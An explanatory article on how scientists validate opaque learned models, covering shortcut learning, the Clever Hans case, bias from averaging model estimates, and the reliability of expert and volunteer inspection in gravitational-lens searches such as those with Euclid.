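# How scientists check learned models whose decision rules were never written down

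## What checking a learned scientific model involves

A learned model is a computer program that turns inputs into answers using a rule that an algorithm fitted to examples, not one that a person wrote. Astronomers use such models to find rare objects in survey images, particle physicists to identify the debris of collisions, and chemists to predict how molecules will react. Scientists can check a formula or an ordinary program by reading it, but they mostly can't check a learned model this way. They need other ways to find out whether its answers are right and whether it bases them on information relevant to the scientific question.

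### From a written rule to a fitted one

Suppose an astronomer wants to find gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or several images. She might write the selection rule herself and keep every bright red galaxy with a bluish, elongated smudge within three arcseconds of its centre. A colleague can read that rule and see, before anyone runs it, that it will miss lenses whose background object is red and will pick up spiral galaxies, whose blue arms fit the same description.

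A neural network can do the same job. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this through many layers until it produces a single score, near 1 for a lens and near 0 for anything else. There may be millions of weights, which start out random. A training algorithm sets them without using any rules about arcs or gravity. It compares the network's scores with the correct labels for a large set of example images, computes a penalty for the errors, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, repeating these steps many thousands of times.

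Anyone can print out the finished weights. Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that the mathematics is fully open to inspection, but in general nobody can translate it into statements about the thing under study. Philosophers call this opacity. It extends to the model's features, which are the properties of the input on which its answer depends. The astronomer chose colour, shape and distance as the features in her own rule. Ratti (2026) gives a comparable case from psychiatry in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A specialist can pick out cortical thickness from brain scans as a quantity worth measuring, while a network builds its own features from the raw pixels, and these may match no concept that a psychiatrist has. The lens network's answer might depend on the curvature of an arc, or equally on how sharp the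 image is.

The standard way to judge a learned model is the held-out test. Developers set some labelled examples aside, train the model on the rest, and measure its performance on the ones they set aside. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, describe this as machine learning's whole standard of truth. They consider it much looser than the standard in physics, where a theory must also connect with other well-confirmed principles. For a search, two numbers matter most. Here is an invented test on 100,000 galaxies, 100 of which are lenses.

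| | Model selects | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not a lens | 320 | 99,580 | 99,900 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Purity, also called precision, is the share of selected objects that are correctly identified, here 80 of 400, or 20 per cent. Completeness, also called recall, is the share of all true objects that the search finds, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Plain accuracy is nearly useless in this case, because the model classifies 99.66 per cent of the galaxies correctly, while a program that rejected everything would classify 99.9 per cent correctly. Purity also depends heavily on how rare the objects are. With the same error rates, the model would select about 800 lenses and 3 other galaxies from a test set of 1,000 each, for a purity above 99 per cent. A stricter threshold on the score usually raises purity but lowers completeness. Which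 to favour depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be, as Ratti notes of such measures generally.

### Clever Hans

All these numbers count right answers, but right answers can come from the wrong source. The classic demonstration is Hans, a horse owned by a German named Wilhelm von Osten. In the first years of the twentieth century, Hans appeared to add, read, spell and name musical notes, mostly by tapping a hoof. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, the psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled a panel of 13 experts, who examined the demonstrations and found no trickery, and von Osten was in fact not cheating.

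Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions, as he reports in *Clever Hans*. He showed the horse number cards, sometimes without letting anyone else present see them. Hans answered correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8 per cent of 49 trials when no one knew it. For sums, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result.

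The information was therefore coming from the people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests where he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner with the blinders still on. The second result rules out the explanation that the blinders merely upset him. In an earlier round with smaller blinders, no one could say in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had caught a glimpse of the questioner, and he answered correctly in 72 per cent of those 39. Von Osten counted such doubtful cases as tests without sight, so he could believe that the horse did not need to see anyone.

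The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly after posing a problem, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when Hans reached the right count, which stopped it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Pfungst got similar results in 26 tests of this sort. Spectators who did not know about the signals never noticed them, however closely they watched, and they took the horse's hesitations for thought. When a signal came late, Hans would pull back a hoof already on its way down, as if he had noticed his own mistake.

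### Shortcuts and artefacts

Machine-learning researchers call the same failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests, whose examples come from the same source as the training data, but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's example, a simple network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by location.

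At least three rules would have passed the original test, because these stars and moons differ in shape, position in the frame, and number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). The people who set the task meant the model to use shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over the alternatives.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, defines shortcuts by the features a model uses, whereas the older definition relied on test results. Someone must first specify which input features are relevant to the intended task. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target is then spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition makes it clearer that a model can rely on a shortcut without making any errors on the available data, because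 a spurious correlation can be perfect.

The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. Water birds appear in front of water more often than land birds do, so a classifier that looks at the background will do fairly well even on perfectly collected photographs. A sampling correlation arises when, for example, only the water-bird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. Artefacts are patterns that come from how people collected, simulated or labelled the data, and not from the phenomenon. A scientific shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the available data by using an artefact or some other cue unrelated to the scientific question. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from others.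 It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Models often learn spurious features because training supplies images and labels but no rule for getting from one to the other. According to the survey, models tend to learn whatever is easiest to fit, and they rely more on a spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. Noisy relevant features are common in science, where the signal of interest is often faint and a spurious feature, such as the instrument's name, is easy to detect.

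### Three kinds of check

An output check tests whether the model's answers are correct. Examples are the held-out test and the spot check, in which an expert inspects a small part of the outputs. A rule check looks for the features that produce the answers, for example by tracing calculations inside the network or by applying an explanation method, a technique that estimates which parts of an input, or which training examples, influenced an answer. In an intervention, scientists change the input and observe the answer. This also gives evidence about the rule, without requiring anyone to interpret the network's weights. The horse was studied only from the outside, through the performances that Stumpf's panel watched and Pfungst's interventions with blinders and deliberate nods.

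An output check cannot expose a shortcut that gives correct answers on the data at hand, and the reason is simple logic. Call the intended rule *f* and the shortcut *g*, and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every example *x* in the data. Any score that someone computes by comparing answers with true labels then comes out identical for both rules. Checking more examples does not help, nor does hiring better experts, because every answer they inspect really is correct. Only an example on which *f* and *g* disagree can tell them apart, such as a star in the top left corner. The usual practice of splitting one dataset at random into training and test parts more or less guarantees a shortage of such examples, since whatever artefact runs through one part runs through the other. (How many examples an expert must inspect when the two rules disagree only now and then is a question of sample size.)

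An output check can reveal more when the new data come from a different source, such as another hospital or telescope. Geirhos and colleagues want such tests to become routine, provided that the new data really do differ from the old and the intended answer stays well defined. But the test helps only if the correlation the model relies on doesn't hold in the new data. If the second hospital uses the same tokens and its pneumonia rates follow the same pattern, the model will pass again.

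Interventions can also mislead, because a doctored image may look like nothing in the training set and the model's answer may change for that reason alone. Pfungst controlled for this kind of problem by comparing the horse's answers when it could and couldn't see the questioner, with the blinders on in both cases. Researchers also have to guess what to change, and they can guess wrong for a long time. Von Osten, for example, put ear-muffs on the horse because he thought it heard his unspoken questions.

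One useful variant changes the training as well as the input. Researchers train a control model without the scientifically relevant information to see how well it can score. Geirhos and colleagues mention programs that answered questions about a film without access to the film. Hogg and Villar point out, about regressions in general, that if a properly trained model predicts a label better than chance, the inputs contain information about the label. Failure proves little, because a better model might have found that information. A control model that scores well therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the full model uses it. Even so, the burden of proof moves to anyone who claims that the full model does not use the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues would put the burden there from the start. They adapt a maxim from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model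 with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance.

### Candidates and results

How much these checks matter depends on how scientists use the model's outputs. Some models only propose candidates. Astronomers confirm or reject each of the lens network's 400 galaxies by other means, so a claim that a given galaxy is a lens rests on that confirmation. Hogg and Villar regard this use as safe, whether the candidates are molecules to make in the laboratory or odd objects in a sky survey. In other work, scientists use the outputs directly in a result without confirming each one, as when they compute how stellar age varies across the galaxy from a catalogue of a hundred thousand estimated ages.

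When a model is used to find candidates, follow-up removes the 320 false lenses but doesn't recover the 20 real ones that the model rejected. If the network favours lenses with bright blue arcs, the final list will misrepresent the population even if every object on it is genuine. Anyone who uses the list to estimate how common lenses are is no longer using the model only to find candidates. Hogg and Villar ask projects that select data this way to preserve the exact version of the model, so that later analysts can run it on simulated objects and measure what it tends to miss.

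Hogg and Villar use an artificial example to show that when a model's outputs enter a result directly, the result can be wrong even if the model has passed every conventional check. They generated stars, each with an age, a known orbital distance from the galactic centre, and a noisy mock spectrum of 110 numbers that depended weakly on age. Older stars were mostly closer to the centre. A small network learned to estimate age from the spectra of 4,096 stars. On 2,048 held-out stars, its estimates were noisy but showed no strong bias. Hogg and Villar then applied it to 100,000 more stars and plotted average estimated age against distance. The curve missed the true relation by about 30 standard errors. Using the 4,096 original labels directly gave a less precise answer that agreed with the true relation.

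When a spectrum contains little information about age, the best single guess lies close to the average age in the training set. The estimates are therefore too low for the oldest stars and too high for the youngest, even though this example has no shortcut or artefact and all three groups of stars came from the same process. Noise hides this bias in the estimate for a single star, but averaging over many stars reduces the noise without reducing the bias. If each estimate has scatter *σ* and a group of *N* stars shares a bias *b*, the group average has a standard error of *σ*/√*N* and is still biased by *b*, however large the group. With *σ* = 2 and *b* = 0.2, a hundred stars give a standard error of 0.2, and the bias is hard to notice. Ten thousand stars give a standard error of 0.02, so the same bias puts the average off by ten standard errors.

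They also warn that surprising results are more likely to be checked than expected ones. Cosmologists train fast models, called emulators, to replace simulations that are too slow to run thousands of times. If one experiment using an emulator confirms what everyone expected and another finds something strange about neutrinos, funders will pay to repeat only the second with the full simulation. Emulator errors that happen to produce the expected answer go unnoticed, and the published record drifts towards what people already believed.

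### Does opacity matter?

Duede connects the distinction between candidates and results to a long-standing one in philosophy of science, between the context of discovery, in which people come upon an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. He argues that opacity is a problem when a network's output is itself the claim that needs justifying, but has no bearing on whether a finding is justified when the output only directs attention and the finding is supported by other evidence.

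Duede's clearest example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric properties of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so they concluded that a link probably existed. By measuring how strongly each input affected the network's error, they narrowed the search to three geometric quantities. They then formulated a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it, and proved a theorem. The network does not appear in the proof. Ranking the inputs could itself count as interpreting the model, but Duede argues that it only saved time, since a search through combinations of inputs would have found the same three.

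His other case, on earthquakes, is less clear-cut. A network predicted where aftershocks would fall much better than existing theory did, scoring 0.85 against 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Seismologists compared its predicted patterns with known physical quantities and found three, not previously thought relevant, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. In Duede's view, a theory revised to include these quantities is then supported by its own physics and predictive success. But if the network had picked up an artefact of the earthquake records, quantities chosen because they match its predictions could reflect the same artefact, and testing the new theory on the same records would not reveal it. His argument requires that a result can be justified independently of the network, which is fully possible for a theorem but only possible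 to some degree for most empirical work.

Despite their warnings, Hogg and Villar agree with much of this. They too think scientists may use tools they do not understand, such as the infrared detectors that astronomers trust for precise measurements without following the solid-state physics. In some places they want the most flexible model available, because a signal is more credible if even a very flexible, opaque model of the background cannot explain it away. Opacity also does not cause the bias in their stellar ages. Their definition of machine learning includes large linear regressions, whose estimates would still be pulled towards the training average even if scientists could read the coefficients. A model can therefore pass a check of its rules and still produce outputs that give misleading averages.

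Ratti disputes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's claim that machine learning pushes humans out of the centre of science because people may be unable to interpret its internal representations. Ratti divides control over a scientific tool into two conditions, each a matter of degree. "Tracking" requires that what the tool does meets standards the discipline accepts, and "tracing" requires that at least one scientist can follow how it reached its result. Shortcuts are failures of tracking. On this view, the harm opacity does depends on the scientist's goal. A cancer biologist who wants a mechanism, with named molecules acting on one another in order, cannot get it from a model with a vast number of entangled parts. A biologist who wants to sort tumours into classes can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, and Ratti concludes that control over that task is intact.

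That conclusion is too quick, because comparing classes with measurements checks only the model's output. If the tumour samples from one hospital differ both in how technicians prepared them and in how ill the patients were, a model that recognises the preparation will still agree with the clinical data. The comparison is informative only to the extent that the measurements come from samples without the suspected cue. Ratti argues more persuasively that, because these models classify well but explain badly, biologists who adopt them gradually drift towards questions of classification. Using the models therefore influences the standards by which biologists judge them.

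Both Duede's argument and the case for treating candidates as harmless depend on the independent check being reliable. A proof is about as reliable as a check can be. But the first check on a candidate gravitational lens is usually a person looking at a small image, and researchers have to measure how often that person is right.

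## How reliably experts recognise gravitational lenses

In strong gravitational lensing, one galaxy lies almost exactly in front of another, and light from the more distant galaxy (the source) reaches a telescope along several paths around the nearer one (the lens). Astronomers use the effect to measure the total mass of the lens galaxy, including its dark matter, and to study sources that would be too faint without the magnification. Less than 0.1 per cent of observed galaxies line up closely enough, according to *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026).

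If the alignment is perfect and the lens is round, the source forms a ring, and the angular radius of that ring is the Einstein radius. It also sets the rough spacing of the images when the alignment is less than perfect. For a simple model of a galaxy's mass,

*θ*<sub>E</sub> = 4π(*σ*/*c*)² × *D*<sub>ls</sub>/*D*<sub>s</sub>,

where *σ* is the spread in the speeds of the lens galaxy's stars, *c* is the speed of light, *D*<sub>s</sub> is the distance from us to the source, and *D*<sub>ls</sub> is the distance from the lens to the source. With *σ* = 250 kilometres per second and a distance ratio of one half, the Einstein radius is about 0.9 arcseconds, or 0.00025 degrees. Lines and colleagues cite a theoretical average of just 0.4 arcseconds. In images taken from the ground, the atmosphere blurs every point of light into a patch roughly an arcsecond wide. Astronomers call this blurring seeing,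 and it makes the arcs of a small lens run into the light of the lens galaxy.

### Why people inspect what a network selects

Astronomers usually confirm a candidate by taking a spectrum and looking for two redshifts, one from the lensing galaxy and one from the galaxy behind it. Redshift is the stretching of light, which indicates distance. Astronomers can also fit a lens model to test whether one plausible mass and one source would produce the observed image. Neither method is practical for millions of galaxies, so a network makes a first selection and experts search that selection for candidates worth following up.

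A search by Savary, Rojas and colleagues, described in *Strong lensing in UNIONS* (2022), illustrates how much sorting networks can leave to experts. They trained three networks on simulated lenses and averaged their scores. On a test set of 1,060 simulated lenses and 1,060 other galaxies, a threshold of 0.5 gave a purity of 1 and a completeness of 0.96. With the same threshold, the networks selected 9,460 of 2,344,002 galaxies from UNIONS, a survey of the northern sky. Six of the astronomers kept 133 of these, or 1.4 per cent. If all the rest were false, the networks wrongly selected about 0.4 per cent of ordinary galaxies. That rate would produce about four mistakes in the test set, too few to change its purity much, but more than 9,000 in the survey.

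Every step after the network depends on the people who look at the images. Lines and colleagues call expert inspection the most reliable way to identify lenses from images alone, but this ranking against other methods doesn't show how often experts are right.

### Fifty-five graders and 1,489 images

In *The impact of human expert visual inspection*, Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) tested how reliably experts recognise gravitational lenses. They invited members of the strong-lensing community to grade images on Zooniverse, a website for volunteer science projects. Eighty people signed up, and the researchers analysed grades from the 55 who graded more than a quarter of the images. About half of these graded the whole set. The group included 16 professors, 13 postdocs, 15 doctoral students, 3 master's students and 8 citizen scientists, several of whom had experience from earlier lens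 searches. Together they made 66,835 classifications, an average of 45 per image.

Each image came from the Dark Energy Survey and showed a patch of sky 13 arcseconds wide. Graders chose one of four answers: certain lens (more than 90 per cent likely), probable lens (50 to 90 per cent), probably not a lens (2 to 50 per cent) or very unlikely (less than 1 per cent). Rojas and colleagues converted these answers to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, then averaged them to score each image. To mimic a real search, they gave graders no tutorial and did not tell them how many lenses to expect.

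The images came from nine sets. Several of these relied on a network that an earlier search of the same survey had used.

| Set | Images | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated lenses with brightened sources | 150 | Lens |
| Simulated lenses with sources at normal brightness | 150 | Lens |
| Confirmed lenses from the SLACS survey | 11 | Lens |
| "Sure" lenses from the earlier search | 4 | Lens |
| Luminous red galaxies | 150 | Not a lens |
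| Galaxies that the network scored near 0 | 150 | Not a lens |
| Simulated chance alignments | 150 | Not a lens |
| The network's 300 highest-scoring galaxies | 300 | None |
| Random galaxies that the network scored from 0.1 to 0.9 | 300 | None |

Rojas and colleagues also showed 105 of the images twice, 15 from each of the seven larger sets, at random points in the sequence. (The sizes above do not quite add up to 1,489 even with the repeats. Elsewhere in the paper, the simulated lens sets have 160 images each.)

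To simulate a lens, they started with a survey image of a luminous red galaxy, a massive type that often acts as a lens, and a Hubble Space Telescope image of a more distant galaxy. They calculated how the red galaxy's gravity would distort the image of the distant one, blurred the result to match the survey, and added it to the survey image. The Einstein radii were spread evenly from 0.8 to 3.0 arcseconds. In the brightened set, the distant galaxies were about 2.5 times brighter than normal. They made the chance alignments the same way, but without bending the light, which left an undistorted galaxy beside a red one. These images serve as a control because anyone who judged only by the presence of the added galaxy would mistake them for lenses.

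### What the graders missed

The graders reliably found large, bright arcs, but they recovered few lenses with an Einstein radius below about 1.2 arcseconds, roughly 1.2 times the seeing. They also rarely recovered faint arcs, those with a signal-to-noise ratio (the arc's light compared with random fluctuations in the image) below about 25. Recovery fell more gradually with signal-to-noise ratio than with radius, and the graders still found around 20 per cent of lenses with ratios between 4 and 10. Rojas and colleagues cite a forecast that about 40 per cent of the lenses in the Dark Energy Survey have Einstein radii below 1.2 arcseconds. Experts would discard most of these even if a network selected every one.

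The graders also mostly rejected the 11 real lenses from SLACS, although spectra had confirmed all of them and Hubble images show them clearly. Most of these lenses have Einstein radii below 1 arcsecond and very bright lens galaxies. A vote of "very unlikely" was therefore much weaker evidence against a lens than its wording implied. It was meant to indicate a chance below 1 per cent, but about 20 per cent of such votes on labelled images were cast on lenses.

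Experts mistook non-lenses for lenses much less often than they missed real ones. Lenses received 99 per cent of the "certain" votes on labelled images and 83 per cent of the "probable" votes. Most of the non-lenses scored below 0.3, although Rojas and colleagues say in their conclusions that all of them did. Chance alignments scored somewhat higher than the other non-lenses, but few experts mistook them for lenses.

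Individual graders varied widely around the averages. Some found about 60 per cent of the labelled lenses while accepting few non-lenses, and more cautious graders found half as many. A few lenient graders accepted more marginal lenses but also more non-lenses. Years in the field, academic rank and stated confidence did not predict who did well, so the experiment gives no reason to let the most senior person decide. However, some of the groups were very small, with only three people calling themselves "not confident", so the experiment could have missed a modest trend.

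Graders were also inconsistent with themselves. In 3,797 repeat classifications, they gave the same answer 73 per cent of the time. They moved up one step in 15 per cent of cases, down one step in 10 per cent, and by more than one step in about 2 per cent. The overall figure slightly overstates their consistency, because many of the repeated images were easy to reject. Confident graders repeated the two extreme answers about three-quarters of the time but the two middle ones only about three-fifths of the time. In a search, careful judgement matters most for the objects that receive these middle answers.

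### How many graders a score needs

Since one person's answer is unreliable, search teams average several. Rojas and colleagues used their data to simulate teams of one to twenty people. For each size, they drew 200 random teams, recalculated the scores of the labelled lenses from the team's answers alone, and compared these with the scores from all graders. Their measure of error is the standard deviation of the difference. For marginal lenses, with overall scores between 0.3 and 0.8, the error was 0.17 with two graders, 0.12 with four and 0.07 with eight. It took six graders to get below 0.1 and 15 to get below 0.05. (Neighbouring answers are 0.33 apart.)

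Much of this follows from the rule that averaging *n* independent answers divides their scatter *s* by √*n*. Setting *s* to 0.24 reproduces the errors for two and four graders and gives 0.098 for six. For 15 graders it gives 0.06, a larger error than the simulation found. The simulated error is probably smaller because the teams came from the same pool of about 45 graders per image that produced the overall score, so a team of 15 supplies about a third of the score it is compared with. If the comparison were with a much larger, separate crowd, a team would need about 23 graders to reach 0.05, though six would still be about right for 0.1.

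"Error" here also means distance from the crowd's average, which may be wrong. A larger team balances optimistic and pessimistic graders but cannot correct a mistake that almost everyone makes. Most teams would reject the SLACS lenses, and larger teams would reject them more consistently. The stellar ages in Hogg and Villar's example had the same problem, since averaging removed the noise but not the bias. Averaging reduces noise only if the answers are independent, which is why Rojas and colleagues advise team members to grade separately and not defer to senior colleagues.

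### Why the network found more simulated lenses

The network's scores did not correlate strongly with the graders' scores. Rojas and colleagues infer that the graders and the network probably respond to different features of the images. In both simulated sets, the network identified about 1.6 times as many lenses as the graders, and most of the difference came from lenses with Einstein radii below 1.2 arcseconds.

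The network may be detecting real signals too faint or blurred for people to see. But it was trained on simulations made in the same way as the test images, so it may instead have been recognising some property of the simulations that real lenses lack. Rojas and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusions from its performance.

The brightened set reused images from the network's training, which probably inflated its score there. However, the small lenses in that set, below 1.2 arcseconds, were not training images, so the network cannot have memorised them. It also gave low scores to most of the chance alignments, so it wasn't simply detecting an added galaxy. It could still be relying on a subtler artefact. All the simulated arcs came from one smooth, simple model of how mass is distributed in a galaxy, and the chance alignments can't be used to test whether the network relies on this,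 because they contain no arcs.

The network also gave high scores to some of the SLACS lenses. These are real lenses, so they are the best evidence that the network detects something useful in small lenses. But there are only 11 of them, and their lens galaxies are unusually bright. Without a comparison with equally bright galaxies that are not lenses, it is hard to know whether the arcs or the galaxies raised the scores.

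Graders gave most of the network's 300 highest-scoring survey galaxies scores around 0.2. Because lenses are rare, most of the 300 are probably false positives, but they could in principle include many small lenses that people cannot see. The experiment had no spectra to check this. Deciding between the two explanations would take spectra or sharper images of galaxies that the network scores high and people score low.

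More recent networks agree with experts much more closely, at least on the objects they score highest. Lines and colleagues describe a 2026 search that used five networks on images from Euclid, a European space telescope. For two of the best networks, experts classified none of the 1,000 highest-scoring objects as non-lenses. But most of the five had trained partly on real candidates that experts had graded, so some of this agreement comes from the training and isn't evidence that both are right. If experts overlook small lenses, networks that learn from their grades may miss them too.

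### Are people a reliable pruning step?

Rojas and colleagues conclude that people are "a reliable pruning step for lens candidates" and that highly scored candidates are almost certainly lenses. How far these conclusions apply to a real search depends on the images they used. Of the 765 labelled images in the table, 315 (41 per cent) were lenses.

The 99 per cent accuracy of "certain" votes depends on how common lenses were in the labelled set. That set had 0.7 lenses for every non-lens, and 99 "certain" votes went to lenses for every one that went to a non-lens, so one such vote multiplied the odds of a lens by about 140. Among the galaxies that the UNIONS networks selected, the odds were about 1 to 70, if the final 133 candidates are all real and no others are. One "certain" vote would raise those odds to only 2 to 1, so a third of such votes would be wrong. This estimate is rough because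 it relies on a rounded percentage and assumes that non-lenses in the two groups are equally hard to tell from lenses.

A team's combined score is more accurate than a single vote as long as its members make different mistakes. They are more likely to make the same mistake when an object that isn't a lens looks like one, as a ring galaxy or a spiral with faint arms can. To keep the task short, Rojas and colleagues did not deliberately include spiral, ring, irregular or merging galaxies. Yet these are common in real searches. In the UNIONS selection, 950 objects were identified as spirals, 361 as ring galaxies and 238 as mergers, each by at least one inspector. The network's top 300 images may well have included some of these galaxies, and the graders gave most of the 300 low scores. But the images had no labels, so nobody can say whether those with high scores were lenses or convincing spirals.

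Better evidence that top candidates are mostly real lenses comes from outside the experiment. Rojas and colleagues cite a follow-up campaign in which Tran and colleagues targeted 79 candidates. Spectra confirmed 53 as lenses and definitely ruled out only 4. Most of the others still looked like lenses but lacked one of the two redshifts needed to confirm them. So experts are good at picking out convincing lenses. The claim is weaker for marginal candidates, and pruning removes most of the small lenses, which are a large part of the population.

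### Disagreement in real searches

The six UNIONS inspectors disagreed widely even though they used the same guidelines. They first looked quickly through grids of images and kept the 4,626 objects that at least one of them had flagged. Each inspector then graded these individually as a secure lens, a maybe lens, a single arc or a non-lens. Inspectors graded between 119 and 822 objects each as secure or maybe. A total of 1,423 objects received one of these two grades from at least one inspector, but on average from only 1.7 of the six. The inspectors agreed most on the secure lenses, and all six never graded the same object as a single arc.

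The experts decided the final list in a joint session, where an object stayed on the list only if everyone agreed. This left 32 secure lenses and 101 possible ones. If one vote had been enough, the list would have been more than ten times as long, so the result depended heavily on the rule for combining opinions. Discussion produces a single list, but it doesn't show who was right. It also removes the independence between judgements that averaging relies on.

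Acevedo Barroso, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid*, compared two teams on the same images. Forty-one experts searched 12,086 images from one of Euclid's first fields, with no network preselecting the images. The organisers had also hidden six simulated lenses among them. The first team scanned grids of many galaxies and then looked at the promising ones individually. The second team split into three groups, each of which looked at a third of the images one galaxy at a time, and then all three groups regraded the survivors. The experts did not communicate within or between teams.

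The organisers discarded the choices of one member of the first team, who had selected 15 standard deviations more galaxies than the others' average. This halved the number of galaxies with only one vote. In the second team's final round, somebody gave a positive grade to 673 of 691 galaxies, but the organisers kept those answers because final grades went by majority vote. The first team had nearly twice as many candidates as the second in the top two grades, A (sure lens) and B (probable lens). Acevedo Barroso and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the display, since looking at galaxies one at a time in the first round seems to have led people to reject more of them. The teams also had different members, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the membership.

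The combined grades gave 3 A and 13 B candidates, and Acevedo Barroso and colleagues fitted a lens model to each.

| Grade | Valid lens model | Undetermined | No valid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Between 31 and 69 per cent of the 16 candidates are lenses, depending on the undetermined cases. The sample is small. The modellers also judged by eye whether a fit was plausible, so modelling is a stronger check than inspection but still depends partly on human judgement. Even so, the share of real lenses is well below what the 2023 experiment would suggest for candidates that a majority of experts had accepted.

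Euclid's sharper images help experts find smaller lenses, but blur is evidently not the only obstacle. From the sizes of the five lenses with valid models, Acevedo Barroso and colleagues estimate that their method misses most lenses with Einstein radii below 0.57 arcseconds, with an uncertainty range of 0.31 to 0.65. In the Dark Energy Survey, the limit was 1.2 arcseconds, or 1.2 times the width of the blur. Euclid's limit is smaller, but it is about two to four times the width of its 0.16-arcsecond blur. Light from the lens galaxy can hide a small arc even in a sharp image, and the experts looked at images that still contained that light.

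In the large Euclid search of 2026, experts still differed greatly in how readily they gave an A. In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) suggest that experience, fatigue and the vague boundary between "probable" and "possible" may explain the differences. They collected a median of ten grades per object, the same number that *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (2025) had used, and corrected for each expert's habits. To do this, they counted how often each expert gave each grade to objects that the other experts, on average, rated A, B, C or X (not a lens). They used these counts to decide how much weight to give that expert's grades in the final grade.

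Suppose one expert gives an A to 80 per cent of the objects that others rate A and to 60 per cent of those they rate B, while a stricter colleague gives an A to 50 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. The first expert is then only 4/3 times as likely to give an A to an object that others rate A as to one they rate B, while the second is ten times as likely. The correction removes the effect of individual optimism, but its standard is still the consensus, so mistakes that most experts share remain. Holloway and colleagues propose calibrating experts against lenses confirmed by a future spectroscopic survey and replacing grades with probabilities. The calibration would establish how often an A is right. To find out how many lenses experts wrongly reject, the survey would also have to take spectra of objects they had graded X.

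## How large lens searches divide review among models, volunteers and experts

Experts can grade thousands of images in one search, but a survey such as Euclid supplies millions, so search teams first use models and volunteers to narrow them down. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (Walmsley, Holloway and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week search of Euclid's first quick data release (Q1), which covers 63 square degrees, about 0.45 per cent of the area that the telescope will survey.

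| Stage | Objects |
|---|---|
| Sources in the Q1 catalogue | 29,767,644 |
| Ranked by networks | 1,086,554 |
| Shown to volunteers | 115,329 |
| Graded by experts | 7,362 |
| Grade A (confident lens) | 250 |
| Grade B (probable lens) | 247 |

The 497 objects with grade A or B make up the catalogue of candidates.

### One lens's route through the search

Before running any network, the team made its largest cut by keeping only sources brighter than a fixed limit, which removed about 90 per cent of the galaxies and about 25 per cent of the lenses. To remove stars, they also dropped everything listed by Gaia, a satellite that maps stars. They later found that this had removed some bright nearby galaxies that may be lenses, which no later stage could recover.

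Five networks then ranked the remaining objects. One of these objects was the Teapot lens, a rare system in which one galaxy lenses two sources at different distances. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) lists its five ranks as 144, 2,349, 15,214, 310,534 and 417,140. Two networks ranked it far too low for human review, but the experts still received it because every object in any network's top 1,000 went straight to them. Volunteers received every object in any network's top 10,000, and later the next 10,000 from the two best networks and some of the next 10,000 from the others. The networks chose very different objects, with 4,712 distinct ones across their five lists of 1,000.

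About 1,800 volunteers took part through Space Warps, a lens-finding project on the Zooniverse website. They saw each galaxy in four colour versions and marked anything that looked lensed. Based on their votes, another 2,650 objects went to the experts.

Sixty-one professional astronomers graded the objects, and each object received ten grades. A grade of A counted as 3 points, B as 2, C (possible lens) as 1 and X (not a lens) as 0. Walmsley and colleagues averaged the points and adjusted for how generous each expert usually was. An average above 2 made an object grade A, and one between 1.5 and 2 grade B. An object with five As, three Bs and two Cs would score 2.3 before the adjustment, so an object can be grade A without all the experts agreeing.

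Finally, software fitted a lens model to 488 of the candidates. The software subtracts the light of the foreground galaxy, traces the remaining light back through a trial distribution of mass, and adjusts that mass until the arcs come from one plausible source. The model reproduced the image for 374 candidates, but people then judged from the models that 315 of these were lenses and 59 were not. In 42 of the 59, the modelling revealed no counter-image, the second image of the source that lensing should produce. The Teapot lens was among the 315, with a convincing model for both of its sources.

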